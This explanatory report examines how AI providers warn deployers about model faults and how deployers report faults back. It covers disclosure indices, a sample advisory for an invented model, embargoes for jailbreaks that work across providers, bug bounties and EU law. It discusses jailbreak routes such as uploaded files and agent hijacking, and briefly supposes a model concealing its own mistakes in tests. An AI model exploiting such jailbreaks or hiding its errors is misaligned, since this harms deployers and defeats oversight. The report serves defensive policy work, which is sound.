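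These alerts are useful because they show a deployer exactly which piece of work to inspect. But OpenAI has no published obligation to warn its other customers, even if it notices the same behavior in hundreds of customers' products. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft do not appear to promise this publicly either. Some large customers may have negotiated broader warnings in private contracts.

### How much providers disclose

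Two projects have tried to measure companies' public disclosure more systematically. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) assessed 13 organizations, using more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. It covered four practices that Partnership on AI had set out a year earlier in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*: sharing information on usage, supporting research on social impact, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. The assessment divided these into 19 smaller processes (Smith, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026).

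Incident reporting was rated lowest of the four. Partnership on AI rated the leading companies' progress as moderate and everyone else's as limited. The ratings measure progress over a year, so a company could earn "moderate" and still disclose very little. Companies voluntarily reported some security incidents but often overlooked broader harm to users and society, and they put more effort into collecting feedback on security than on other safety problems. Similarly, OpenAI sends personal emails about a data breach but posts only a short public entry about a behavior fault.

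*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used a more detailed method, scoring 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled the other six reports, including Anthropic's, from public documents. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then challenge the results. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. CRFM, the Stanford center that helped create the index, reports in its summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), that this was 17 points lower than a year before. The researchers had replaced or tightened most of the indicators in between, so companies may not have become that much more secretive.

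Seven indicators cover what happens after a model's release, such as whether the company discloses misuse and major security incidents and whether it accepts reports of flaws. OpenAI met five of these, Amazon and Anthropic met four each, and Google met three. Microsoft declined to take part. All four scored companies did better in the category covering the safeguards and guidance they offer downstream developers, where they got full marks.

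Both projects measure public disclosure, so neither can count confidential warnings. None of the index's indicators covers whether a provider contacts its customers directly when it finds a fault, so a company could get a perfect score for the period after release without ever warning a deployer about a model's behavior.

### Warnings that stay with the file

People may not act on a warning after it is published. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, published in October 2026, examined 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a public security database had flagged as dangerous. The warnings were about unsafe files rather than the models' answers. Some files could run an attacker's code as soon as someone loaded them, and others contained backdoors.

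The researchers found 3,757 of the flagged models (22.1%) in 5,040 GitHub projects. The flagged models were also the basis for 419 others, and 1,239 web applications on Hugging Face referred to them. One sentiment classifier had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects. Of the 24 models derived from it, only four had switched to a safer file format. The recurring code patterns that the researchers extracted showed no sign that developers checked where a model came from or made it safe before loading it.

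These figures somewhat overstate the danger. The flagged model with the most references is one that Hugging Face uses for software testing, and a reference in code does not prove that the model ever runs. Some developers may also have added the reference before the warning appeared. Even so, a scanner can detect an unsafe file automatically, whereas a fault in behavior may show up only with certain prompts. If so many projects still refer to files that carry a public warning, a note about behavior on the original model's page is unlikely to reach people who use models derived from it.

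Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 people who build software on existing models, surveyed another 86, and compared their concerns with 874 incidents from a public database. The developers generally knew how AI can fail, but they often did too little about it, especially when preparing a project and choosing a model. They complained of poor documentation and a lack of concrete guidance. The study covers everyday software, not safety-critical systems, whose builders already have stricter rules. A notice that only urges caution would add little for these developers, because they need to know which version to avoid and what to do instead.

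For open models, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends disclosure centers that send out flaw reports by subscription. A company or agency would subscribe to a tag such as "Llama 3.3" and receive every report with that tag. This approach is promising because the developer would not need to know who had downloaded the model. But a business using a renamed model derived from Llama 3.3 would have to know the model's origin to choose the right tag.

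### What software advisories offer

Software companies have tools for this matching problem. Longpre and colleagues explain that a flaw's CVE number comes from one of many organizations authorized to issue them for particular products. MITRE, a US nonprofit, handles disputes. The vendor can then publish its advisory in a machine-readable format, such as the Common Security Advisory Framework, so that a customer's tools can compare it with a list of the software the customer runs.

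Another document, the VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, prevents false alarms. A supplier uses it to declare whether a flaw in a component affects its product, choosing one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. Suppose an accounting program includes a library with a serious flaw, but never uses the function that contains it. Security scanners would still flag the program. A "not affected" statement spares customers an urgent but unnecessary repair.

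Warnings from a provider could work well in the middle of the AI supply chain. A company that has built a medical triage tool on a provider's model knows how the tool uses the model, but its hospital customers do not. If the provider announced a fault in long conversations, the company could check whether its tool allows them and tell the hospitals, which would otherwise each have to ask.

Warnings first require a list of components, or bill of materials, and the formats in use were designed for ordinary software. *TAIBOM* (2025) considers a flaw discovered in a code library that developers used to train or run a model. SPDX, one common format, can connect the flaw to a file or package but not to models trained with that library. CycloneDX, another format, describes flaws in more detail but does not connect them to dependencies between models. Model cards, the descriptions that accompany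 many published models, contain no such information. *TAIBOM* proposes signed records that tie a running system to its exact code, weights and settings. The paper is comparing rival formats with its own proposal, which is a reason for some skepticism, but the gap it describes left developers using flagged models from Hugging Face.

Even a complete list would not solve the problem of faults in behavior. The four VEX statuses treat a flaw as either present or absent, but a model may fail once in 50 attempts with one system prompt and once in 5,000 with another. "Fixed" also fits poorly when a new classifier blocks a jailbreak only most of the time. Version numbers are also less reliable for models, as Anthropic's server bugs showed.

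There is also no ready alternative catalog. The AI Vulnerability Database, run by volunteers, gives each entry its own number, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only 40 public vulnerability entries in it, all from 2022 and 2023. The database focuses on flaws that arise during development and does not cover models in use.

### A sample advisory

An advisory for a model can follow the structure of a software advisory, but give a measured failure rate and the conditions under which the fault appears instead of a yes-or-no status. In the invented example below, a provider called Larkfield has installed new server software, and a pinned version of its Heron 3 model has started to make mistakes although its weights have not changed.

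| Part | Text of the advisory |
|---|---|
| Reference | LF-2026-014, version 2, November 18, 2026, 15:00 UTC. Replaces version 1 of November 17. |
| Problem | The model sometimes drops the minus sign when it extracts negative amounts from tables in long documents. |
| Affected versions | heron-3-2026-08-12, through our API since November 10, 09:00 UTC, and through Northmoor Cloud since November 12, 14:00 UTC. The name heron-3-latest points to this version. |
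| Unaffected versions | heron-3-2026-05-20, which runs on the old server software, and all downloaded copies of Heron 3. |
| Conditions | Inputs of more than 60,000 tokens (about 45,000 English words) that contain tables. We found no increase in errors on shorter inputs. |
| Measured failure rate | We tested 2,000 long documents. The output had at least one missing minus sign in 84 cases (4.2%; 95% confidence interval 3.4% to 5.2%). With the old server software, it happened in 6 of 2,000 cases (0.3%). |
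| Possible harm | A product that uses these amounts without human review could treat a refund as a charge. |
| What to do now | Split documents into parts of less than 60,000 tokens, or switch to heron-3-2026-05-20. Both brought the rate back to about 0.3% in our tests. Asking the model to check its work did not help. |
| Past outputs | Search your logs for long inputs since the start times above and process those documents again. |
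| If you resell access | Please forward this advisory unchanged to your customers today, and tell us when you have done so. |
| Status | We know the cause and are testing a fix. We will announce the fix separately for our API and for Northmoor Cloud. |
| Next update | November 19, 15:00 UTC, even if we have nothing new to report. |
| Contact | Reply with the reference number and the IDs of any requests that went wrong. |

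The main difference from OpenAI's September entry is the failure rate. An accounting firm that processes 500 such documents a day can work out that about 21 of them will contain an error, compared with one or two normally. It can also see why it had not noticed the errors, since an employee who checks 20 documents at random has about a 42% chance (0.958^20) of finding none with the fault.

Many other deployers can see from the conditions that they can ignore the advisory. A business that uses the same version to answer short emails is not affected and can tell its customers so. The 4.2% applies only to Larkfield's test documents, so the accounting firm's own rate could be much higher or lower. Larkfield could publish its test so that customers can run it on their own files.

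A misalignment finding would be harder to describe this way. Suppose Larkfield had seen Heron 3 conceal its mistakes in 12 of 5,000 test runs. Larkfield might not know which conditions caused the behavior, and it could not recommend the older version until it had run the same tests on that version. But it could still describe what it had seen, advise deployers to have a person check the agent's work, and set a date for the next update.

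## How much detail to give before a fault is fixed

The invented advisory about missing minus signs could safely go to every customer because it would not help an attacker. A warning about a jailbreak might help one, and a provider that emails the details to thousands of customers can hardly expect those details to stay secret, especially since an attacker can open an account like anyone else. But if the provider says nothing, deployers will keep running products that people can abuse and will have no reason to take precautions.

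The chance that a warning leaks rises quickly with the number of recipients. Suppose each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, independently of the others. With 30 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 3% (1 − 0.999^30). With 5,000, it is over 99%. Even if each recipient's chance of leaking were only one in ten thousand, the chance with 5,000 would still be about 39%.

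Software security has three main approaches to disclosing flaws. Under full disclosure, whoever finds a flaw immediately publishes all the details. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately, and both keep quiet for an agreed period, the embargo, while the vendor prepares a fix. Under tiered disclosure, most recipients get protective advice, such as switching off a feature, while a small vetted group, perhaps the members of an industry exchange, gets the technical details.

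Supporters of full disclosure argue that it lets users protect themselves immediately and embarrasses vendors into acting, while those who favor embargoes argue that publishing early mostly helps attackers. Both arguments depend on how vendors and attackers behave.

### Evidence from software

It is hard to show that publicity makes vendors work faster. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzes Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang's data on flaws from 2001 to 2003. Publicly disclosed flaws took longer to patch than those only the vendor knew about. This may be because people tended to report the worst flaws privately, and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the post concludes that patches took about 35% longer when the report was private. The difference was about 90% for minor flaws and 13% for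 severe ones.

The published output does not seem to support this conclusion, though. In this type of model, a positive coefficient normally means that a patch arrives sooner, and the overall effect of private reporting was positive. The model also explained little of the variation. This reanalysis is therefore poor evidence that publicity puts pressure on vendors, although it may well do so.

The evidence about attackers is better. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, estimated how the number of attacks changes when a flaw becomes public and when a patch comes out. Patches reduced attacks on flaws that were already known, but a patch for a secret flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then gradually declined. The spike probably occurs because attackers study the patch to find out what it repairs. Releasing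 a fix is therefore a form of disclosure, even if the vendor explains nothing.

The case for an embargo also depends on attackers not already knowing about the flaw. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras used data from 11 million computers to look for attacks that began before the flaw was disclosed. eWeek reports that these attacks began an average of 312 days before disclosure, and in one case 30 months before. These figures cover only flaws that attackers found first, so they show how long a secret attack can last but not how common such attacks are.

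Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023), in *The CVE Wayback Machine*, give a better idea of how common such attacks are. From March 2021 to March 2023, they kept about 300 cloud servers running at any one time, replaced each after about ten minutes, and recorded the traffic sent to them. They found about 146,000 attempts to exploit 63 newly published flaws. For 10% of the flaws, the attacks began before publication. Half of the attacks that no available defense would have stopped came in the first 30 days after publication.

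The defenses in this study were rules for intrusion detection systems, which recognize attacks in network traffic. Only eight of the 63 flaws had a rule before publication, and an affiliate of the company that writes the rules had discovered five of those eight. Many other rules followed within ten days of publication, so the company could evidently write them quickly once it heard about a flaw. The researchers calculated that if every rule that arrived within 30 days had been ready on the day of publication, the share of flaws with a rule in place before the first attack would have risen from just over half to 65%.

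This is good evidence for telling a few capable defenders early. The real benefit would be smaller than estimated, because the researchers assumed that customers install new rules immediately. People outside the favored group can also be left unprotected for longer. Non-commercial users received these rules 30 days late, after the most dangerous month had passed.

Attackers have since become faster. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates that attacks on a vulnerability now start an average of seven days before the patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days to five. Attacks probably begin sooner, since Pauley and colleagues often saw them more than a month before the government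 listed the flaw. Long embargoes and publishing before defenders are ready are therefore both riskier than they used to be.

### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft has run a tiered system for years, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). It gives companies that make security products technical details before Microsoft's monthly patches come out, and occasionally proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that an attack works. Members usually get the details two weeks early and sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to a Register article quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code*. Each member can protect all of its own customers, so Microsoft can reach a great many computers by trusting only a small number of companies.

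Some of that trust has been misplaced. In 2012, after attack code for a flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature leaked, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement.

The events of 2025 are harder to interpret. In May, a researcher at a hacking contest in Berlin demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws* reports that attackers began probing SharePoint servers on July 7, hours after some MAPP members had received the details. Hackers eventually broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). Microsoft blamed groups linked to China and investigated whether a member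 had leaked the information, but it was still unclear in August how the hackers had learned of the flaws. The timing is suspicious, but skilled attackers could have found the flaw on their own, particularly after learning that someone had broken into SharePoint at the contest.

Microsoft restricted the program in July. Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that the limits apply in countries where companies must report vulnerabilities to the government, which would include China. About a dozen Chinese companies belong to the program. Members in the affected countries no longer receive proof-of-concept code. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* adds that they now get a more general written description, at the same time as the patches.

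These restrictions address a problem that vetting cannot solve, since an honest member can still have a legal duty to pass on what it learns. An AI provider that shares jailbreaks with a trusted group would have to consider the laws the members are subject to, as well as their track records. The restrictions also mean that customers of the affected companies now have to wait longer for protection.

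### Jailbreaks that work on several models

Unlike a Microsoft patch, a classifier that an AI provider adds on its own servers gives attackers no code to take apart. Attackers can find out that an old trick has stopped working, but they learn less from this than they would from a change in the code. If a jailbreak affects only one provider's models, the provider can usually block it first and explain afterwards, without causing the spike in attacks that Arora and colleagues found.

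This is no longer safe if the same jailbreak works on several providers' models, because the first company to explain its fix would show attackers how to get past the others' safeguards. Software vendors that share a flaw can agree to publish once all of them have patches. A similar agreement between model providers could delay publication forever, because a classifier or further training often makes a jailbreak less reliable without stopping it completely.

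It would be more sensible to agree on a date at the start and have each provider reduce the jailbreak's success rate as far as it can by then. But some people will keep running old versions of open-weight models, so publishing the details will put them at risk whatever the date. This is a good reason to withhold the jailbreak's exact wording permanently in the most dangerous cases, while still publishing how well each provider's defense works.

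Providers also need more than one working example. Pauley and colleagues followed attacks on Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library, and found that attackers kept disguising them in new ways in the days after the flaw became public. Detection rules written for the first attacks missed some later ones. A filter that recognizes one phrasing of a jailbreak is likely to miss others in the same way. Providers should therefore share an explanation of the technique and varied examples with each other and with companies that make filters for AI products. They should also share them with cloud platforms, because one platform can install a filter for thousands of deployers.

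Many jailbreaks circulate on social media. Once one does, withholding its details is no longer worthwhile, because an embargo mainly keeps the information from deployers who haven't seen the posts.

### Misalignment findings

A misalignment finding usually needs less secrecy. Telling people that a model sometimes conceals its mistakes will not make it do so more often. OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests on each other's models in August 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulated tests of misuse. A business choosing between these models could use the comparison without seeing the test prompts.

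Some details call for caution. If a particular kind of instruction sets off the behavior, an attacker could use it. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test less informative. A provider can withhold the instruction and the test questions and still report how often the behavior occurred and in what sort of task.

A more common reason for delay is uncertainty. Researchers often see misaligned behavior only in tests they designed to provoke it, and it may be much rarer in a deployer's product or never occur there. If a provider warned customers about every odd result, they would soon ignore its warnings. But deployers have difficulty investigating for themselves. A business that tries 200 tasks before launching its product will probably miss a behavior that appears once in a thousand tasks.

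If a behavior could do serious harm, the provider should therefore send an early warning like the one suggested for Larkfield's Heron 3, even though some of these warnings will prove unnecessary. The provider should also state in the warning how closely the test resembled ordinary use. A deployer whose agent can issue payments might then require a person to approve them for a few weeks, while one whose model only suggests headlines could reasonably do nothing.

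### Does the detail change what a deployer can do?

The same reasoning suggests that a provider can decide what to put in a warning by asking whether each detail would change what the deployer can do. If a detail would not, sending it to everyone brings some risk and no benefit.

| Detail | What a deployer could do with it | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions and platforms | Switch to another version | Every deployer |
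| The kind of harm, such as false promises to customers | Decide whether its product is at risk | Every deployer |
| The dates when the jailbreak worked | Search its logs | Every deployer |
| The route, such as uploaded files | Turn off uploads for a while | Deployers that use the feature, if the provider cannot block the jailbreak itself |
| How often a misaligned behavior appeared in tests | Decide how closely to supervise the model | Every deployer |
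| The wording of a working jailbreak | Usually nothing that the provider isn't already doing | Other providers, filter makers and cloud platforms |
| Known ways around the new safeguard | Usually nothing | The provider's own staff and vetted testers |

Of these details, the route an attack takes is the hardest to decide whether to disclose. A bank that knows a jailbreak arrives through uploaded files can stop accepting files, but an attacker who reads the same warning learns where to look. The provider has to weigh how many deployers can act on the warning against how much it narrows the attacker's search. Sometimes the provider can avoid this choice by turning off the affected feature.

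The answer also depends on how the deployer runs the model. A business that uses an API can leave most of the defense to the provider. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has to install its own filter, and it needs examples of the jailbreak to check that the filter works. But the provider may know nothing about this hospital and has no easy way to vet it. The provider, or an independent testing lab, could instead run the jailbreak against the hospital's setup and report only how often it succeeded.

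A provider applying this test to its own failures could easily persuade itself that an embarrassing detail is useless. It may also fail to see how a deployer could use the information. Deployers should therefore be able to ask for more detail and explain why they need it. A fuller account after the embargo would let outsiders judge whether the provider had withheld too much.

### Secrecy about cryptography in December 2026

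A recent case applied tiered disclosure on a large scale, to flaws that researchers found while testing AI models rather than flaws in the models themselves. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately discovered weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

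Everyone else received advice. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that on December 2 US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed the discoveries, and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, and told them which older methods to remove. Some companies were in a middle tier. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who confirmed that he had been briefed but said he could not yet give all the details. He advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common kinds of encryption.

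By the test above, withholding the methods was justified, because an operator can install the new encryption without knowing how to break the old one. But the vague warnings caused confusion, and Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports experts' assurances that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Part of the confusion may have come from the timing. On November 30 Anthropic had published separate findings about lattices, the mathematical structures that much post-quantum cryptography relies on, and readers could easily have concluded that the new encryption was flawed. The joint statement said that the two sets of findings were unrelated and that the US post-quantum standards were unaffected.

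Anthropic had been more open when less was at stake. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail two new attacks that affected no system in use.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser commented on the government's announcement on December 4, a day before the companies' statement, which cites her. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use and people need time to prepare. She opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is sound regardless, and it applies to embargoes too. If others can make the same discovery, secrecy provides only limited time, which people must use to replace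 the vulnerable systems. Operators of encrypted systems can move to new standards, but deployers facing a jailbreak that works on every provider's models have no such replacement, so they need more specific advice about limiting the damage.

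## How deployers report faults back to the provider

A provider can warn deployers only about faults it knows of, and many faults first do harm inside a deployer's product. When a clinic's chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose, the patient complains to the clinic, while the provider has at most a record of a question and a plausible answer. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who had problems with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. If users of AI products behave the same way, most complaints about a model will go to deployers.

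Privacy terms can also leave the provider without a record. Under zero data retention, a provider agrees not to store a customer's prompts and outputs after the model has answered. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. The provider can still run automatic checks while the model is working, but its staff can't later read the conversation that went wrong, so the deployer may hold the only copy.

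Some deployers are hard to reach. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* covered 264 AI vendors, including makers of applications as well as model providers, and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability, compared with 8% of model providers alone. An outsider's report may therefore stop at the deployer and never reach the provider.

### From a complaint to a report

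Suppose the accounting firm in the Larkfield example notices the missing minus signs before Larkfield does, because a client complains that a refund appears as a charge. The cause could be the software that extracts text from PDF files, the firm's prompt, the Heron 3 model or the documents themselves. To find it, the firm changes one part of its product at a time and reruns the same 200 long documents. This scenario is invented, like the rest of the example.

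| Setup | Documents with a missing minus sign |
|---|---|
| The product as clients use it | 9 of 200 |
| Different text-extraction software | 8 of 200 |
| A much shorter prompt | 9 of 200 |
| The older pinned version of Heron 3 | 1 of 200 |

The errors almost disappear with the older version, so the fault is probably in the newer version or in the servers that run it, but the firm cannot tell which. The firm also needed a fairly large test, because a test of only 50 documents would have had about a 12% chance of showing no errors.

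Real faults are often hard to trace. When Claude Code got worse in spring 2026, it looked to many users as if the model had weakened, but Anthropic had changed the tool around it. Researchers consulted by Longpre and colleagues doubted that people reporting a fault can know whether training data or a system prompt caused it, especially in a closed system, and suggested making that question optional. Providers would be wise to follow this advice, because they can compare reports from many customers, and ten reports without a diagnosis may point to a cause that no single deployer could have found.

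Before sending anything, the firm has to remove its clients' confidential data. It can replace the names and amounts in a document with invented ones, then run the document again to check that the error still appears. Ordinarily it could send the ID of the failed request and let Larkfield look up the conversation, but under zero data retention Larkfield has not stored it. Certain material must stay out of the report entirely. If a model produces child sexual abuse material, possessing or submitting the evidence may be illegal, and child safety experts advised Longpre and colleagues to direct such evidence to the appropriate authorities.

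The firm's report should give the exact version, the platform, the dates, the failure rate and a working example, and explain what the firm has already ruled out. Companies that receive reports also want to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, because this affects how quickly they must act. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, and only CERT's and Google's include this question.

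### Where a report can go

Providers have established channels for reporting conventional security flaws and pay well for the reports. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that critical vulnerabilities in OpenAI's core products can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and exceptional ones much more. People who aren't seeking a reward can report flaws through security mailboxes and web forms.

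The routes for reporting faults in a model's behavior are narrower. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March, and Anthropic later started a program for jailbreaks that get hacking help from Fable 5. The table also includes two programs taken from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), and the rules of those programs may have changed since.

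| Program | What it accepts | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, ways around account restrictions | Excluded, except in private campaigns on certain harms |
| Anthropic's public bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Excluded, as are harmful content and hallucinations |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 program | Ways to get dangerous hacking help from the model | Accepted |
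| Google's abuse bounty | Prompt attacks, extraction of training data, model theft | Excluded |
| Meta's bounty | Privacy and security flaws | Outside its scope |

The private campaigns focus on the most serious risks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited experienced researchers to find a single prompt that would make GPT-5 answer all ten of the company's questions on biological and chemical dangers. Anthropic (2025) has run similar invitation-only programs and also accepts reports from anyone who finds a universal jailbreak for such dangerous uses.

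Most vendors that mention jailbreaks in their policies refuse to treat them as vulnerabilities. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* counted 11 such vendors, of which only three accepted jailbreaks, and seven that mentioned hallucinations, of which only one accepted them. Google's reasons for refusing jailbreaks were that they affect only the user's own session and that a complete fix may be impossible. The first reason makes sense when someone tricks a chatbot on their own account, but not when a customer talks a bank's chatbot into promising a refund, because the bank, as the deployer, bears the cost.

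A provider may still accept reports of problems that its bounty doesn't cover. In its bounty policy, Anthropic asks people to email jailbreaks and other safety problems to a dedicated address, but its voluntary commitments page lists a different address for the same purpose. This is a small inconsistency, but Longpre and colleagues found that having two or three addresses for different kinds of report confuses even experienced researchers.

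The bounty rules also suit independent researchers better than deployers. Anthropic requires participants to create their test accounts with a special email address and label every request they send. A business that discovers a flaw in last week's traffic cannot do this retroactively. OpenAI accepts reports of agent hijacking only if the attack works at least half the time. An attack that works one time in five would not qualify, even though an attacker could try it again on the next customer.

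None of these programs covers the missing minus signs. The accounting firm would have to open a support ticket or, if it is a large customer, call its account manager. There is little public evidence of how often such tickets reach the engineers who could fix the model. Complaints helped Anthropic find its infrastructure bugs in 2025, but only after weeks of reports.

### A common system for flaw reports

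*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel et al., 2025) proposes a more systematic way to report flaws in general-purpose AI. People who find flaws would use a standard form and follow agreed rules for testing. Providers would accept reports of a broad range of flaws and offer a safe harbor, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith. A coordinating body would then pass each report to every provider whose models might share the flaw.

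The standard form has made the most progress. FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues presented in June 2026, has up to 30 fields, six of them required, while existing forms have between seven and 53. Reporters can download the finished report or send it to several recipients at once, chosen from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. CERT, MITRE, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among those that helped to develop the system, and several organizations have committed to receiving reports through it. There is no evidence yet that it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

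*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found safe harbors in 67% of the disclosure policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of the others. But their wording can leave gaps. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow its bounty policy, but jailbreaks are outside that program, so someone who tests them cannot be sure of protection. The promise also does not mention account suspension, which a deployer may fear more than a lawsuit.

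Coordination is the least developed part. FLARE-AI can suggest recipients, but the reporter still decides who gets the report, and nobody has to check that every affected provider has received it. Longpre and colleagues also leave for future work the flaws that matter most to deployers, those that spread through fine-tuning or API dependencies.

Wei and Heim's study gives reason for caution about relying on goodwill. They compared incident reporting in nine industries, including nuclear power, healthcare and rail, and found that systems rarely succeed at both learning from failures and punishing those responsible. The threat of a fine discourages voluntary reports, so they suggest a separate system for each purpose. But even a system without penalties needs companies to take part. When US railroads copied aviation's confidential reporting scheme, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei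 and Heim suspect that AI developers, who compete fiercely and already withhold technical information, could be just as reluctant.

They also make a strong case for collecting near misses. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI failures follow a similar pattern, a provider that hears only about harmful failures will miss most of the evidence. If an employee at the accounting firm corrects a missing minus sign before the client sees it, the fault is the same one that would have angered the client, but the firm has much less reason to report it.

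### A legal duty to tell the maker

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices, requires one kind of upstream report. Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component of its product, including an open-source component, must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. The manufacturer must also deal with the vulnerability in its own product, and if it has developed a fix, it must share the code or documentation. Under the Act, these duties apply from December 11, 2027.

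Much of this would suit AI models. The report goes to the party best placed to repair the component, and the manufacturer needs to know only its own supplier. The manufacturer must also report a flaw once it finds it, before anyone suffers harm, whereas the AI Act's duty on deployers to tell providers about serious incidents begins later and covers only high-risk systems. Sharing fixes would also be useful, since a deployer that has written a filter for a jailbreak could give it to the provider, which could then protect everyone else.

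But the Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which excludes most model faults. A hidden instruction that makes an agent leak customer data would probably count, and some jailbreaks might, but missing minus signs and flattery would not. It is also unclear whether the duty covers models that run on a provider's servers. An open-weight model inside a product looks like a component in the ordinary sense, while a model that the product calls through an API looks more like an outside service. The Act treats remote processing as part of a product only if the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for its development.

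Copying the duty with a broader definition would create another problem, because thousands of deployers see wrong answers every day, more than a provider could investigate. The law would need a threshold, such as a repeated fault that could cause serious harm. A vague threshold would make the duty easier to evade. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers, under unclear US rules on reporting defects, denied that problems were related to safety, and how one later recalled cars for the same problems the regulator had identified.

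Article 13(6) also gives the reporter no right to an answer. Elsewhere the Act requires manufacturers to provide a contact address for vulnerability reports and a policy for handling them. A version for AI should also require the provider to tell the deployer whether it already knows of the fault and whether it can reproduce it. Otherwise, deployers would have to report faults and get little in return.

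### Why deployers stay silent

A deployer that reports harm creates evidence that it knew about the harm, and the provider may blame the deployer's own prompt. According to Wei and Heim, fear of identification and reprisal is one of the main reasons people in other industries do not report, and it persists even when reports are anonymous. Only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allow anonymous reports. Anonymity would also help deployers less than individuals, because the details of a product often reveal who runs it and the provider may need to ask the deployer questions. A provider could help more by promising not to use a report against the deployer in a dispute over who caused the fault.

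Confidentiality is a more practical obstacle. Replacing real data with invented data often solves it, but some faults appear only with the original text. The provider could then let a customer release a single conversation to named engineers for a few days, while keeping zero data retention for everything else. The bounty terms would also need to change. Anyone who submits a report to Anthropic's program gives the company full rights to use the report's data, including sharing details with third parties as needed to address the flaw. A law firm could hardly agree to this for a client's conversation, though a security researcher easily can.

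The export controls that followed the Amazon researchers' finding about Fable 5 gave deployers a new reason to worry about losing access. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request. Katie Moussouris, a security expert with whom Anthropic shared the findings, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to them (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Although a provider cannot guarantee that a government will react calmly, it can promise not to suspend a customer for reporting a jailbreak in good faith. It can also agree with governments in advance on how to judge a jailbreak's severity, which is one purpose of Anthropic's draft scale.

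Many reporters also expect no reply. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, 65% of the policies that mention AI included a commitment on response times, compared with 31% of the others. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports to its bounty program within three business days, but an acknowledgment does not tell a deployer whether its product is safe to use. Reports written by AI are also making it harder for companies to find the good ones. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, writes that a flood of these reports led Google to freeze its bounty for open-source software. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, writes that GitHub has split its program into a public and a private one.

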